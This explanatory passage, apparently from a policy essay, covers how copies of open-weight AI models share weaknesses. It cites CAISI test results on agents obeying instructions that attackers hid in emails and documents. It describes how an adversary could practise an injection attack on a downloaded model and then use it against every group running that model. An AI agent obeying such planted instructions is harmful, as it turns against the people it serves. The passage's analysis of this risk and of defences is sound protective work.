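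Copies of a model can share flaws that involve no secret plan. An AI agent that reads email or documents may obey instructions hidden in them by an attacker. In its September 2025 tests, CAISI found agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow such instructions. An entrencher can download the same model as its opponents, practise on its own machines until an attack works, then use it against every group running the model. Newer models may resist better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against the model, but that it resisted attacks developed specially for it less well than closed American models did.

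A company can fix a flaw in a closed model for everyone at once, but each holder of an open model has to hear about the flaw and obtain a corrected version, which people cut off from the internet may never do. They would be safer with several unrelated models stored in advance. A 4-bit copy of Olmo 3 32B takes up about 16 gigabytes, roughly 1 per cent of the space that Kimi K3 needs. It is much weaker, but it could read the same ministry accounts, and a person could then check the entries where the two models disagreed.
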